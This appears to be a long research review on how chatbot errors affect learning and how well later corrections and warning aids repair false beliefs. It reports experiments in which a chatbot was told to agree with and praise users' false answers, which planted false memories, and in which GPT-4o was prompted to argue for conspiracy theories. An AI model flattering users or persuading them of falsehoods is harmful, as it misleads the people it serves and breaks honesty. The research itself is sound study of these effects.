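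The study of the marking program also suggests that noticing errors affects how much people learn. Students described in plain English what short pieces of Python code did, received a mark, and then answered slightly altered versions of the same questions. When the program marked a wrong answer right, students learned less, largely because they didn't discover the mistake. Many skimmed or skipped the rest of the feedback, and they seemed reluctant to admit that an answer was wrong after the program had marked it right.

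Marking a right answer wrong did less consistent harm, and it gave students good reason to look again. These errors lowered later scores among students who took part through a survey, sometimes because the students reworded a good answer until it was too vague to count as correct. The errors didn't significantly lower scores among students the researchers interviewed as they worked. Li, Hsu and colleagues think the interviewed students thought more carefully because they were explaining their reasoning aloud.

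### Was the right answer there too?

Someone who reads a bad explanation next to the correct answer can notice that the two don't match. In Kumar's first experiment, everyone who received an explanation also saw the correct answer. If the second experiment did the same, participants would have known when an explanation ended in the wrong number, and could have discarded the number while keeping whatever was useful in the method. The student who thinks the median is 8 would see that the answer was 4 and might realize that she should have sorted the list.

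Learners in the statistics course could look up the correct information in the textbook and on the web, but having access to it didn't protect most of them from errors. Cited sources have the same limitation, since hardly anyone opens them.

Showing the correct answer on the same screen isn't always enough either. The marking program showed model answers and a labelled diagram after every question, including when it had wrongly marked a student's answer correct. Those students could have compared their answers with the model answers, but they believed they were right, so they had little reason to. A correct answer probably helps most when learners are also clearly told that their own answer is wrong.

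### Slips and false rules

Kumar and colleagues conclude that "certain types of errors may not be as detrimental as previously thought". How much an error harms learning may depend crucially on its type. Suppose a chatbot sorts a list correctly, finds that the two middle numbers are 4 and 7, and gives the median as 6 instead of 5.5. A student who follows this explanation still learns the right method. If the chatbot never mentions sorting, she learns a wrong method and will get most later questions wrong by using it.

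Participants in Kumar's first experiment adopted the strategies shown in the explanations, so a correct method can still teach something despite an arithmetic slip, and a false method could do more harm. Li and colleagues planted factual errors about the topic itself, which are closer to false rules. This might help explain why their results look so much worse.

The more dangerous errors tend to be harder to notice. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) distinguishes errors that students can easily notice from "silent" ones that teach them a wrong concept. The study examined 2,389 pieces of feedback that GPT-4 gave 70 students on a mock statistics exam in Munich and found errors in about 7%, ranging from small technical inaccuracies to misleading explanations. The average student therefore received two or three faulty pieces of feedback, even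 though the teachers had given GPT-4 the correct answers.

One exam question asked which of the mean, median, variance and mode are measures of central tendency. A student who had ticked the median would notice the error at once if the feedback said she had left it out. But if the feedback praised her for including the variance, which measures spread, she would probably accept the praise and go on believing that variance is a measure of central tendency.

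The 7% is much higher than the 0.1% that human tutors flagged in LearnLM's messages to pupils. GPT-4 is an old model, and no tutor could correct its feedback before students saw it. Herklotz and colleagues also counted anything that might confuse a first-semester student, while the tutors flagged only factual errors. One of the Munich researchers, who marks the real exam, read every piece of feedback, and a second checked only those the first had flagged. The count would therefore leave out any errors the first reader missed.

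Teachers can miss such errors too, Knight, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) write in *Ceci n'est pas une explication*, a paper on AI tools for learning languages. The paper warns that faulty explanations may reinforce misconceptions over long-term use. Language learners are especially vulnerable because someone who doesn't yet know a grammar rule can't tell when a fluent explanation of it is wrong.

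People can also keep believing a false rule because it sometimes works. The student who doesn't sort her lists will get the right median whenever a textbook prints the numbers in order, and each right answer will seem to her to confirm her method.

Average scores can hide this kind of damage. Suppose a course has ten topics and the chatbot teaches one of them wrongly. If learners score 63% on the other nine and 27% on that one, their overall average is 59%, only four points lower than it would be without the error. A teacher looking at the average would be unlikely to notice that most of the class has learned one topic wrongly.

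### What learners already know

In the statistics course, people who knew less beforehand lost more when the chatbot was wrong. This would follow if knowledge helps people recognise errors, as it did in Steinbach's experiment.

The marking program produced the opposite pattern. Students with better grades were less likely to notice when it marked a wrong answer right, and their later scores fell further. Their scores had more room to fall, which could explain the larger drop but not why they missed more of the errors. Li, Hsu and colleagues suggest that these students missed more because they were more confident in their wrong answers.

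Such confidence can be reasonable. Suppose the program approves 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An approved answer then has about a 2% chance of being wrong if the student is usually right nine times out of ten, and an 18% chance if she is right half the time. The better student has less reason to reread approved answers, so she will miss a larger share of her mistakes.

Knowledge therefore seems to protect people when they can compare the chatbot's claim with what they know, but less so when the error agrees with something they have just worked out for themselves. The two studies also measured ability differently, one by topic knowledge and the other by self-reported grades, and a student with good grades can still misunderstand a particular concept.

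### Being handed the answer

Students can learn less when they use a chatbot, even if its answers are right, because it saves them the effort of solving the problem. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a maths topic, and pupils practised it and then sat an exam without notes or laptops.

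During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, an ordinary chatbot built on GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which gave hints without revealing the answer. Pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the book group in practice but 17% lower in the exam. Those with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher than the book group in practice and about the same in the exam.

GPT Base was also often wrong. When the researchers asked it each of 57 practice problems ten times, it gave the right answer only 51% of the time. It used a wrong method in 42% of its replies and made an arithmetic error in 8%. The researchers gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions and also told it not to reveal them, so comparing the two can't show whether GPT Base's errors or its ready-made answers caused the harm.

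Each exam problem resembled a practice problem, so Bastani and colleagues had another way to investigate whether the chatbot's errors misled pupils. If they did, pupils with GPT Base should have done especially badly on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot tended to get wrong. The table shows what the study's estimates imply for three extreme cases, in points out of 100 compared with pupils who had no chatbot.

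| GPT Base's replies to the practice problem | Practice score | Score on the matching exam problem |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | +36 | −4 |
| Always a wrong method | −9 | −6 |
| Always an arithmetic error | −13 | −13 |

During practice, pupils using a chatbot that always used the wrong method would have done worse than pupils with only their books. In the exam, they would have done about as well as pupils whose chatbot was always right. The last row is the least reliable, because arithmetic errors were rare and their effect on the exam could be due to chance.

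Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mainly used the chatbot as a "crutch". Most messages to GPT Base just asked for the answer. Arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as wrong methods did, which also suggests copying, because pupils who read the working should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. Someone who copies an answer learns neither the right method nor a wrong one, which would explain why the wrong methods had so little effect on exam results.

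This reading is sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the paper suggests. The estimated effect of wrong methods on exam scores is a loss of about 3 points, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 11 to a gain of 5. Pupils without a chatbot averaged only 32 out of 100 in the exam, so a loss of 11 would be serious. The researchers also measured how often GPT Base was wrong on each problem, not whether a particular pupil received a wrong answer. That imprecision would make any effect of errors look smaller than it was.

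At GPT Base's actual error rates, the same estimates imply a total exam loss of 5.5 points, of which 3.5 would have remained if the chatbot had never been wrong. Ready-made answers would then account for nearly two-thirds of the loss and errors for the rest, but both shares are very uncertain. The Hechinger Report's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, a news article about the experiment, also says that errors may have contributed.

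Pupils with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less or done worse in the exam, although they had. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better when they hadn't. Kumar's participants also felt that they had learned more when they had read explanations, and they were right.

If chatbots were more accurate, most of the errors would disappear, but students would still be tempted to copy the answers. The think tank FutureEd counts *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, the 2026 working paper on AI and mathematics, among a growing number of studies in which students seem to use AI to skip the thinking that leads to learning.

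### Weeks later

These experiments mostly tested people soon after practice, and Steinbach and colleagues list long-term effects as a question for future research. Nobody seems to have planted errors in a chatbot's lessons and tested learners on them a month later.

The timing of a test can change which method of study looks best. *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024) compared chatbots with other sources over three days. University students understood and connected the main ideas well with a chatbot, but books were better for long-term retention. The study did not examine errors, but if people forget what a chatbot taught them faster than what they read in a book, they may forget its errors faster too.

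However, a learner who goes back to the chatbot while revising may meet the same error again, because a strong model such as GPT-6.2 Astra tends to repeat its mistakes. Psychologists have found that repetition makes statements seem truer, which is called the *illusory truth effect*. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) note in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* that even people who know a subject well are susceptible to it.

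### Judging news without the chatbot

Rani and colleagues followed 67 people for four weeks to see whether help from a chatbot made them better at recognising fake news on their own. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news pictures with headlines were real or AI-generated fakes. They then discussed the same four items with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which could search the web and tried to persuade them of the correct verdict. After that, they judged four new items without the chatbot's help.

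The chatbot raised people's accuracy by about 21 percentage points while they had it, but they didn't learn to do better without it. In the round after the chatbot, their accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0.

Errors by the chatbot can't have caused this decline, because the researchers had tested it on 55 items beforehand and removed the six it got wrong. The experiment therefore shows what may happen to unaided judgment when the help is nearly always right.

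The decline came almost entirely from fake news, on which accuracy fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real news hardly changed. Participants seem to have become less able to tell fake news from real news, at least just after using the chatbot. If they had merely become more trusting, they should have accepted more of the real items too, and so judged those more accurately.

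It is less clear whether the 15-point drop reflects a lasting loss of skill. Participants also judged news at the start of each session, before they saw the chatbot, which is the better measure of lasting skill. Accuracy in that round was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, but the difference could be due to chance. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the 15-point drop as a comparison with people's ability before the study, but the researchers compared the rounds that followed the chatbot.

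The study had no group that judged the news without ever using a chatbot, as the researchers acknowledge. The last round came at the end of a 40-minute session, and participants doing the task for the third time may have been bored or in a hurry. Of the 105 people who started, 28 dropped out and the researchers excluded another 10 for failing attention checks, so those who remained may have been unusual.

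Eighteen of the 67 participants at first doubted that the chatbot could teach them anything but came to believe that it had. One wrote in week 4 that the chatbot had taught them to look for the same story in several credible sources. That is good advice, but participants could not follow it in the final round, when they had only the picture and the headline.

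## Whether a later correction repairs the mistaken belief

A student who gets the wrong definition of the median from a chatbot might hear the right one in class a week later. Psychologists studied corrections long before chatbots existed, mostly with news reports, quizzes and exam questions. In their experiments, corrections usually help, but part of the false belief often survives, and the benefit shrinks with time.

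### Remembering the correction and still using the error

Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, gave 64 students 13 short messages about a warehouse fire. In two groups, the fifth message said that a closet had contained cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. One of these groups learned in the next message that the closet had been empty, and the other learned it in the twelfth. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty. Later, everyone answered ten questions that required some inference, such as why the fire had been so intense.

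Students who had read about the paint gave an average of 4.0 answers consistent with carelessly stored materials when the correction came immediately and 3.5 when it came later, compared with 1.3 in the control group. Over 90% of the corrected students remembered the correction, and excluding those who didn't left the pattern unchanged. Psychologists call this reliance on corrected information the *continued influence effect*. An immediate correction worked no better than a late one, so students were probably still drawing on the paint in their answers after they knew it wasn't there.

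In *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993), Johnson and Seifert investigated why people return to false information. When the paint and cylinders were in a shop across the street, students remembered them but rarely used them to explain the fire. People seem to return to false information because it explains something, not just because they have read it. In a second experiment, some of the 81 students learned that investigators had found petrol-soaked rags, which suggested arson.

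| What students read | Answers that fitted the paint and gas | Direct mentions of the paint or gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas in the closet, never corrected | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Corrected: the closet was empty | 4.14 | 3.71 |
| Corrected, with evidence of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Evidence of arson only, no paint or gas in the closet | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The plain denial had almost no effect. A denial that also gave another cause brought students' explanations close to those of people who had never heard about the paint, although the students still mentioned it. Johnson and Seifert (1994) report the same pattern across five experiments in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*.

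A chatbot might tell a gardener that her fig tree's leaves are yellow because she waters it too much. If she later learns only that this was wrong, she still can't explain the yellow leaves, and she may keep watering less. She is more likely to give up the mistaken belief if she also learns the real cause, that the soil lacks nitrogen.

How much influence remains depends on the story. In *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* (2022), 65% of people who read a plain correction to the warehouse fire story acknowledged it but still referred to the false information at least once. For a story about a van crash, the figure was 22%. The study also tested explanations of how the false report had come about. In the fire story, 81% of those told that the report was a mistake still referred to it, compared with 50% of those told that it was a lie. In the crash story,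 the figures were 25% and 18%. An apology for an honest mistake may therefore not help much, though that is how a company would normally describe a chatbot's error.

According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, corrections generally reduce false beliefs but don't eliminate them. They work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong. The statement also cites evidence that corrections work equally well whether they seem to come from an algorithm or another user. A chatbot could therefore be a reasonable source of corrections to its own answers, provided users still believe it.

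### Wrong options that people later recall as facts

Roediger and Marsh (2005), in *The Positive and Negative Consequences of Multiple-Choice Testing*, had people take a multiple-choice test and then a general knowledge test without options, on which they were not supposed to guess. Taking the first test helped people recall the right answers. But the more wrong options they had read, the less it helped, and the more often they gave one of those options as the answer.

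In a later review, Marsh, Roediger and colleagues (2007) attribute this more to faulty reasoning than to familiarity with the wrong options. Someone who wrongly reasons that option C is right may remember that conclusion. The reviewers also judge that the benefits of testing outweigh this drawback.

Feedback reduces later errors, but a few can survive even full feedback. In *Feedback enhances the positive effects and reduces the negative effects* (2008), people studied passages and took a multiple-choice test with immediate feedback, delayed feedback or none. Both kinds of feedback led to more correct answers on a later test and fewer of the wrong options from the first test. In *Sorry, Am I Intruding?* (2025), which used true-or-false tests, some people later recalled false statements even after learning that they were false and seeing the correct information, although this was fairly rare.

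Students are probably more likely to keep believing a chatbot's wrong answer than a wrong option on a multiple-choice test. They know that most of the options on a test are wrong, whereas a chatbot usually gives one answer, with reasons to support it.

### Errors people were sure of

In a 2001 study by Butterfield and Metcalfe, people answered general knowledge questions, rated their confidence and then saw the right answers. They later corrected more of the errors they had been confident about than of those they had been unsure of. Psychologists call this the *hypercorrection effect*. The usual explanation is that people who were sure of an answer are surprised to be wrong, so they pay more attention to the right one.

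Fazio (2010) found support for this in *Understanding the Hypercorrection Effect*. People remembered the source of the feedback better when it corrected a confident error or confirmed a right answer they had been unsure of, both of which are surprising.

Surprise can also make a false correction memorable. In *Memory and truth* (2019), some people who had made an error received another wrong answer as feedback. The more confident they had been in their error, the better they learned the new one (a correlation of 0.40, compared with 0.26 for true feedback). When the original answer was right and the feedback was wrong, confidence had no clear link to learning (0.09), but that comparison had only 16 participants and the three correlations did not differ significantly. A user who was sure of a chatbot's wrong answer might therefore readily learn a second wrong answer if the chatbot "corrects"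 itself wrongly.

The evidence on how long these corrections last is mixed. Fazio found that confident errors stayed corrected a week later. *The hypercorrection effect persists over a week, but high-confidence errors return* (2011) tested people on science questions, half of them at once and half after a delay. After the delay, confident errors were still more likely to be corrected than less confident ones, but some had returned. The researchers told Duke Today (2012) that students might prevent this by practising recall of the right answer instead of just reading it once.

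### Why these findings pull in different directions

The quiz experiments test whether people remember the corrected fact, while the warehouse questions test whether they apply it when drawing conclusions. A person can easily remember the correction and still reason from the original mistake. Quiz feedback also supplies a right answer to replace the wrong one, whereas learning that the closet was empty leaves the fire unexplained. And a correction that works well in the same session may be much weaker a week later.

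A student may confidently believe that the median is the middle number in an unsorted list until her teacher corrects her. The hypercorrection effect predicts that the correction will surprise her and that she will do well on a quiz the next day. The research on wrong test options predicts that she will still occasionally give the old definition. Continued influence predicts that she may define the median correctly but still believe a conclusion she drew with the false rule, for example that most people in her town earn less than she does. She may also go back to the old rule if her memory of the correction fades.

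Of these predictions, hypercorrection is the least certain to apply to chatbots. People in those experiments produced the errors themselves, whereas chatbot users adopt an answer they were given. Users may also be less surprised by a correction, because most people say that AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. If surprise is what makes a correction memorable, people who expect occasional errors could remember corrections less well than people who trust chatbots completely.

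### Does it matter when the correction comes?

In *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021) showed 2,683 people 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after they had rated it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the headlines again without tags.

Tags shown after a headline reduced the number of headlines people misjudged by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for tags shown alongside it. Tags shown before the headline increased misjudgments by 6.6% in one experiment and reduced them by 5.7% in the other. The researchers think a tag works better as feedback on a judgment someone has already made.

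The advantage of waiting came mainly from the true headlines. Late tags lowered belief in false headlines by 0.12 points on a four-point scale and simultaneous tags by 0.08, a difference that could be due to chance. This small result is the more relevant one for a user who has believed something false. Participants also had to rate each headline before they saw the late tag. Chatbot users seldom stop to judge an answer, so feedback may have less of a first judgment to correct.

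In this experiment, the "after" correction came seconds later. Brashier and colleagues suggest that a longer wait might even help, since delayed feedback can work better than immediate feedback on tests. They cite *The Effect of Type and Timing of Feedback on Learning* (Butler, Karpicke and Roediger, 2007), in which participants read passages and then took a multiple-choice test on them. But unlike a student waiting for test results, a chatbot user who learns of an error three weeks later may already have repeated it to a colleague or used it in a spreadsheet.

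The time between the correction and the test seems to matter a great deal. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020), people who had just read a false claim and its correction rated their belief at 1.92 on average, compared with 3.88 for people who had read only the claim. After a delay, the ratings were 3.82 and 5.06. The gap shrank from 1.96 to 1.24, so the correction lost more than a third of its effect. Even then, the corrected group believed the claim no more than people who had never seen it (4.29).

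*Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections* (2023) reports a steeper decline. When researchers tested people immediately, receiving a correction explained 49% of the variation in how much they relied on false claims, excluding variation due to the experiment's other factors. After a delay, this share was only 7%.

Brashier and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that people store both the false claim and the correction, and that the correction fades first. If people simply refused to change their minds, tags shown in advance should have worked best, because readers would not yet have had a belief to change. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* (2021) describes the related *sleeper effect*, in which people stop connecting a claim with the reason to doubt it, so the claim becomes persuasive again.

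Seeing a false claim repeatedly before it is corrected can help or hurt memory for the truth, depending on whether people remember the correction. In *Correcting fake news headlines after repeated exposure* (2024), younger and older adults read false headlines once or three times before seeing corrections. Repetition improved their overall memory for the true details. But when people forgot that a headline was false, their memory was less accurate if they had seen it three times. A user who has looked up the same wrong answer several times may therefore remember the right answer less accurately if she forgets the correction than if she had seen the wrong answer only once.

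### False memories after talking to a chatbot

The experiments so far used text written by people. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent video of a shop robbery. One group then talked to an LLM-based "AI police chatbot" that asked 25 questions, five of them misleading. One of the misleading questions was about a security camera where the robbers dropped off their car, although they had arrived on foot. If the participant said yes, the chatbot agreed, praised the answer and added details.

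One other group answered the same questions in an online survey, and another answered them with a scripted chatbot that gave no such feedback. The control group answered no questions. The table shows the share of the five possible false memories that people reported.

| Group | Immediately | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| LLM chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
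| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |

The false memories from the LLM chatbot were as common after a week as on the first day. The control group's false memories nearly doubled, probably because people remembered less of the video and filled in the gaps, so the difference between the groups shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. The chatbot group was still more confident in its false memories than the control group was.

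These figures show that a false detail can last at least a week when nobody corrects it. The experimenters told the chatbot to agree with people, so the figures don't measure how often an ordinary chatbot would create false memories.

Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, tested a situation closer to everyday use. Their 180 participants read an article, and some then read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. The summary and the chatbot were each either honest or misleading. The misleading summary led to more false memories, and the misleading chatbot led to even more. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* notes that the researchers tested memory only immediately afterwards, and that participants had a single source, whereas people usually compare several.

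Neither experiment tested whether a correction removes the false memories. Fazio's dissertation gives some reason for hope because it reports hypercorrection for false memories of events as well as false facts, but those memories didn't come from a chatbot.

### Correcting a chatbot's falsehoods at once

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a direct test. In the first study, 1,092 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards. The researchers told the model to argue either for the theory or against it.

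The model's arguments for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale, and its arguments against the theory lowered belief by 12.1. The researchers then told the people whose belief it had tried to raise that the model had misled them, and had a second chatbot rebut each of its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced a similar pattern, as did three of the four newer models in a later study. The fourth, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theories even when the researchers told it to promote them, and belief fell by 14.0 points.

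Costello and colleagues conclude that the corrections more than undid the harm, since people whom a chatbot first misled and then corrected ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But belief fell about twice as far, by 12.1 points, among people who heard only the case against a theory. With the ordinary GPT-4o, it fell 3.2 points among those misled and then corrected, and 12.9 points among those who heard only the case against. Some influence of the false claims may have survived, as it did in the warehouse experiments. However, the two conversations had different aims, so the gap could also mean that rebutting particular claims is less persuasive than arguing against the whole theory.

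Unlike most corrections, these also came straight after the falsehoods, covered all of them, and reached everyone who had been misled. Given the fading seen in other experiments, it is risky to assume that the same conversation would work as well three weeks later, or that its effect would last.

### The experiment that would settle it

Nobody seems to have published a study that corrects an LLM's error after a delay and then tests what people retain. Li and Steinbach's experiments with faulty teaching chatbots didn't do so either.

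Such an experiment could give people a chatbot to question about an unfamiliar subject, with one deliberate, harmless error among its answers. Some people would receive no correction until the study ended. Others would receive one immediately, after a week or after three weeks, and a comparison group would get only right answers. Half of the corrections would only mark the answer as wrong, while the rest would also give the right answer and explain it.

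If everyone takes the final test on day 28, people corrected on day 21 have had only a week to forget the correction, while those corrected on day 0 have had four. Late corrections could then look more effective just because they are more recent. The researchers would have to test some people at a fixed time after the error and others at a fixed time after the correction.

The test should cover the fact itself, conclusions that depend on it, and where the person learned it. Participants should also rate their confidence when they first read the answer, to show whether confident errors are easier to correct and whether they return. The study would need about 290 people in each group, plus extra for dropouts, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share of people who still give the wrong answer.

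### The correction has to reach the user

In all of these experiments, the researchers made sure that people saw the correction and knew what it referred to. A chatbot user often has neither advantage. Roughly:

share of mistaken beliefs repaired = chance the correction reaches the user × chance she connects it with her belief × chance she remembers it when it matters

If the three steps succeed 50%, 60% and 70% of the time, only 21% of the mistaken beliefs get repaired.

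Someone who learned from an AI Overview that the Marley museum opened in 1987 may later read the correct year, 1986, in a magazine without noticing the conflict. The magazine gives only the right year, whereas Johnson and Seifert's corrections stated outright that the earlier message about the closet was wrong. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (2021) describes a theory of why this may help, which is that people revise a belief more easily when they have the false claim and the correction in mind together.

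General warnings depend even more on memory. If a company announces that its chatbot gave bad answers in October about museum dates, the reader has to remember that the date 1987 came from that chatbot. By then she may think she read it on a plaque. Chan's participants made a similar mistake when they remembered a car from the chatbot's question as something they had seen in the video. A user who doubted an answer because it came from a chatbot may also lose her reason to doubt it if she later remembers the answer but not the source.

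Her chat history may still contain the answer, but she would need to remember asking. A company could instead search its records for a known error and notify everyone who received it, quoting the wrong answer next to the right one. Brashier and colleagues warn that when some headlines carry a "false" tag, readers may assume that untagged ones are true. Users who receive an occasional correction could likewise come to believe that the chatbot's other answers have passed a check.

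## Which aids help people catch errors

Corrections often fail to reach the people who need them, so it would be better if users caught errors before believing them. Researchers have tried warnings, highlighting, hedged wording, shorter answers and lessons about where models fail. Many of these aids make people reject more wrong answers, but an aid that only makes people more suspicious will make them reject more right answers too. A good aid must therefore raise sensitivity, which is people's ability to tell wrong answers from right ones.

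Suppose a user asks a chatbot 100 yes-or-no questions. When she rejects an answer, she gives the opposite one, which is right if the chatbot was wrong. The chatbot's maker then adds a warning that chatbots make mistakes.

| | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers she rejects (hit rate) | 40% | 80% |
| Right answers she rejects (false alarm rate) | 20% | 60% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.59 | 0.59 |
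| Her correct answers if the chatbot is right 50% of the time | 60 | 60 |
| Her correct answers if the chatbot is right 90% of the time | 76 | 44 |

Suppose a warning cuts the share of a chatbot's wrong answers that a user accepts from 60% to 20%, but also raises the share of right answers she rejects by 40 percentage points. Over 100 questions, if the chatbot is right half the time, she gains 20 correct answers and loses 20. If it is right 90% of the time, she gains 4 and loses 36. Experiments often use a chatbot that is wrong half the time, which makes doubt look more useful than it would be with a current model.

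Trust in chatbots can have the opposite effect to the warning. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, people who trusted chatbots more were more accurate when the chatbot was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

More suspicion can still help when errors have serious consequences. Users can become more suspicious without any aid, but they can't easily tell by themselves which answers to doubt.

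### Searching with an LLM

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments, the first to measure the problem and the second to test a remedy. In the first, 90 people in the United States chose SUVs for an imaginary delivery business. From each of five pairs, they had to pick the one with more cargo space relative to its length. Some used a search engine built on Bing, and the others used a tool built on GPT-3.5, which answered in sentences and gave no links.

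On the first four pairs, where GPT-3.5 was usually right, people using the LLM were correct 95.3% of the time and people using ordinary search 92.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. The LLM group took about 1.6 minutes per pair, compared with 3.4 for the search group. They also enjoyed the task more, rating it 4.4 out of 5 compared with 3.1.

The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner. GPT-3.5 tended to give the 4Runner's cargo space with the back seats up, although the task called for the space with them folded down. Only 47% of people using the LLM chose correctly, compared with 93% of those using ordinary search.

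Of the 51 people who used the LLM, 27 got a wrong answer from it on this pair, and all 27 chose the wrong vehicle. None of them asked it again about a particular measurement after getting the wrong answer. The other 24 got a right answer and chose the right vehicle. Afterwards, the LLM users rated their results as reliable as the search engine users rated theirs.

Among people who searched only once, most of those who got a wrong answer had pasted in the whole question, while those who got a right answer had tended to reword it. All 11 people who made four or more searches got right answers.

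### Highlighting doubtful numbers

In the second experiment, 120 people used an LLM to compare three pairs of vehicles, and the third pair was again the difficult one. One group saw plain text. A second group saw numbers in red when the model's confidence in them was low, and a third group saw both low-confidence numbers in red and high-confidence numbers in green.

On the difficult pair, 26% of people who saw plain text chose correctly, compared with 53% of those who saw only red highlighting and 58% of those who saw both colours. The three groups did about equally well on the easy pairs. Highlighting didn't significantly change how reliable people thought the tool was or how much they liked it.

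Highlighting seems to have worked by getting people to search again. Among those who began by asking for the whole comparison, two of the 19 with plain text made a useful follow-up search on either of the last two pairs. With highlighting, five of 24 did so when the first answer was right and 15 of 31 when it was wrong. People with highlighting therefore searched again mainly when the first answer was wrong, although about half of those with a wrong answer still made no useful follow-up search.

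The colours came from the model's probabilities. An LLM writes by giving a probability to each token that could come next. The tool coloured a number red if its probability was 50% or less and green if it was higher. For a figure such as 47.2, it used the probability of "47". The researchers had to use GPT-3, an older model, because OpenAI didn't provide these probabilities for GPT-3.5.

The researchers also made sure the colours were accurate by giving GPT-3 the true measurements before every search except the first about the difficult pair. Its answers were therefore mostly right and high-confidence, except for that one, which was often wrong and low-confidence. Anyone who searched again about that pair got an answer based on the true measurements.

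Highlighting can work as well as it did here only if the model is less confident when it is wrong and the user has a way to find the right answer. In everyday use, a strong model tends to repeat its mistakes, so asking it again may not help, and the user has to look elsewhere.

The model's confidence is also much less accurate in practice. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and its confidence has an AUC of 0.78, near the middle of the range that Yona and colleagues found in published results. Under the normal-curve assumptions used earlier, highlighting that marks 60% of its wrong answers will also mark 20% of its right ones. In 100 answers, it would mark 6 wrong and 18 right. A user who checked every marked answer would find no error in three out of four, and might soon stop checking.

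Another weakness of token probabilities is that they reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts. A model may split probability between "opened" and "was founded" but give the year a high probability. Spatharioti and colleagues mention an earlier study of programmers in which highlighting the code that people were likely to edit worked better than highlighting the code to which the model gave a low probability.

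### Signals that are sometimes wrong

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested more realistic signals. In their study, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with help from GPT-4o mini, which was right on four of them. Some participants saw only the model's answer. Others also saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on uncertain words. The researchers chose answers without regard to whether the scores were accurate, to reflect how current methods behave, including their overconfidence in wrong answers.

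None of the displays reliably improved accuracy. Shading made people agree with the model more often, perhaps because they assumed that unshaded words were correct. Scores for each step made people less likely to search the web or open the links provided. People seem to have studied the scores instead.

Citations can mislead people in a similar way. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined cases in which a doctor's unaided answer differed from an LLM's. When the LLM was right and the doctor wrong, doctors adopted the LLM's answer 34% of the time if it had no supporting citation and 77% if it had one. When the doctor was right and the LLM wrong, doctors kept their own answer 92% of the time if the LLM's answer had no citation and 35% if it had one.

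Answers with citations were right more often, so the doctors had good reason to pay attention to citations. But they relied on them so much that they failed to catch most of the wrong answers that had one. This is less encouraging than the result from Kim and colleagues, whose participants told right answers from wrong ones somewhat better when they had sources. The doctors' figures for wrong advice come from fairly few cases, and answers with citations may have differed from the others in other ways.

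### A disclaimer, highlighting and a withheld answer

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three aids in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that could be good or bad, and answered again.

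One group saw plain advice. A second saw advice that always ended with a reminder to verify it. A third saw advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink. The last group saw advice that gave reasons for an answer but left participants to work out the answer themselves.

The table shows how often participants declined to switch to the advised answer on the logic questions when it differed from their first answer. The last two columns give the sensitivity and criterion calculated from these rates.

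| Aid | Rejected wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 34% | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Disclaimer | 56% | 29% | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Highlighting | 62% | 48% | 0.36 | −0.13 |
| Withheld answer | 63% | 42% | 0.53 | −0.07 |

All three aids reduced overreliance. Highlighting did so mostly by making people reject more advice, whether it was right or wrong. Only the disclaimer led people to reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more right advice.

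The disclaimer's top result is odd because the disclaimer was the same on every answer and so couldn't show anyone which advice was wrong. If it did raise sensitivity, it must have led people to use knowledge or effort they otherwise wouldn't have used, as the pay and feedback in Shaw and Nave's third experiment seem to have done. The researchers also made 12 comparisons between an aid and plain advice, each testing how often people switched to right advice against how often they switched to wrong advice. Only this one was statistically significant, and one significant result in 12 could easily occur by chance.

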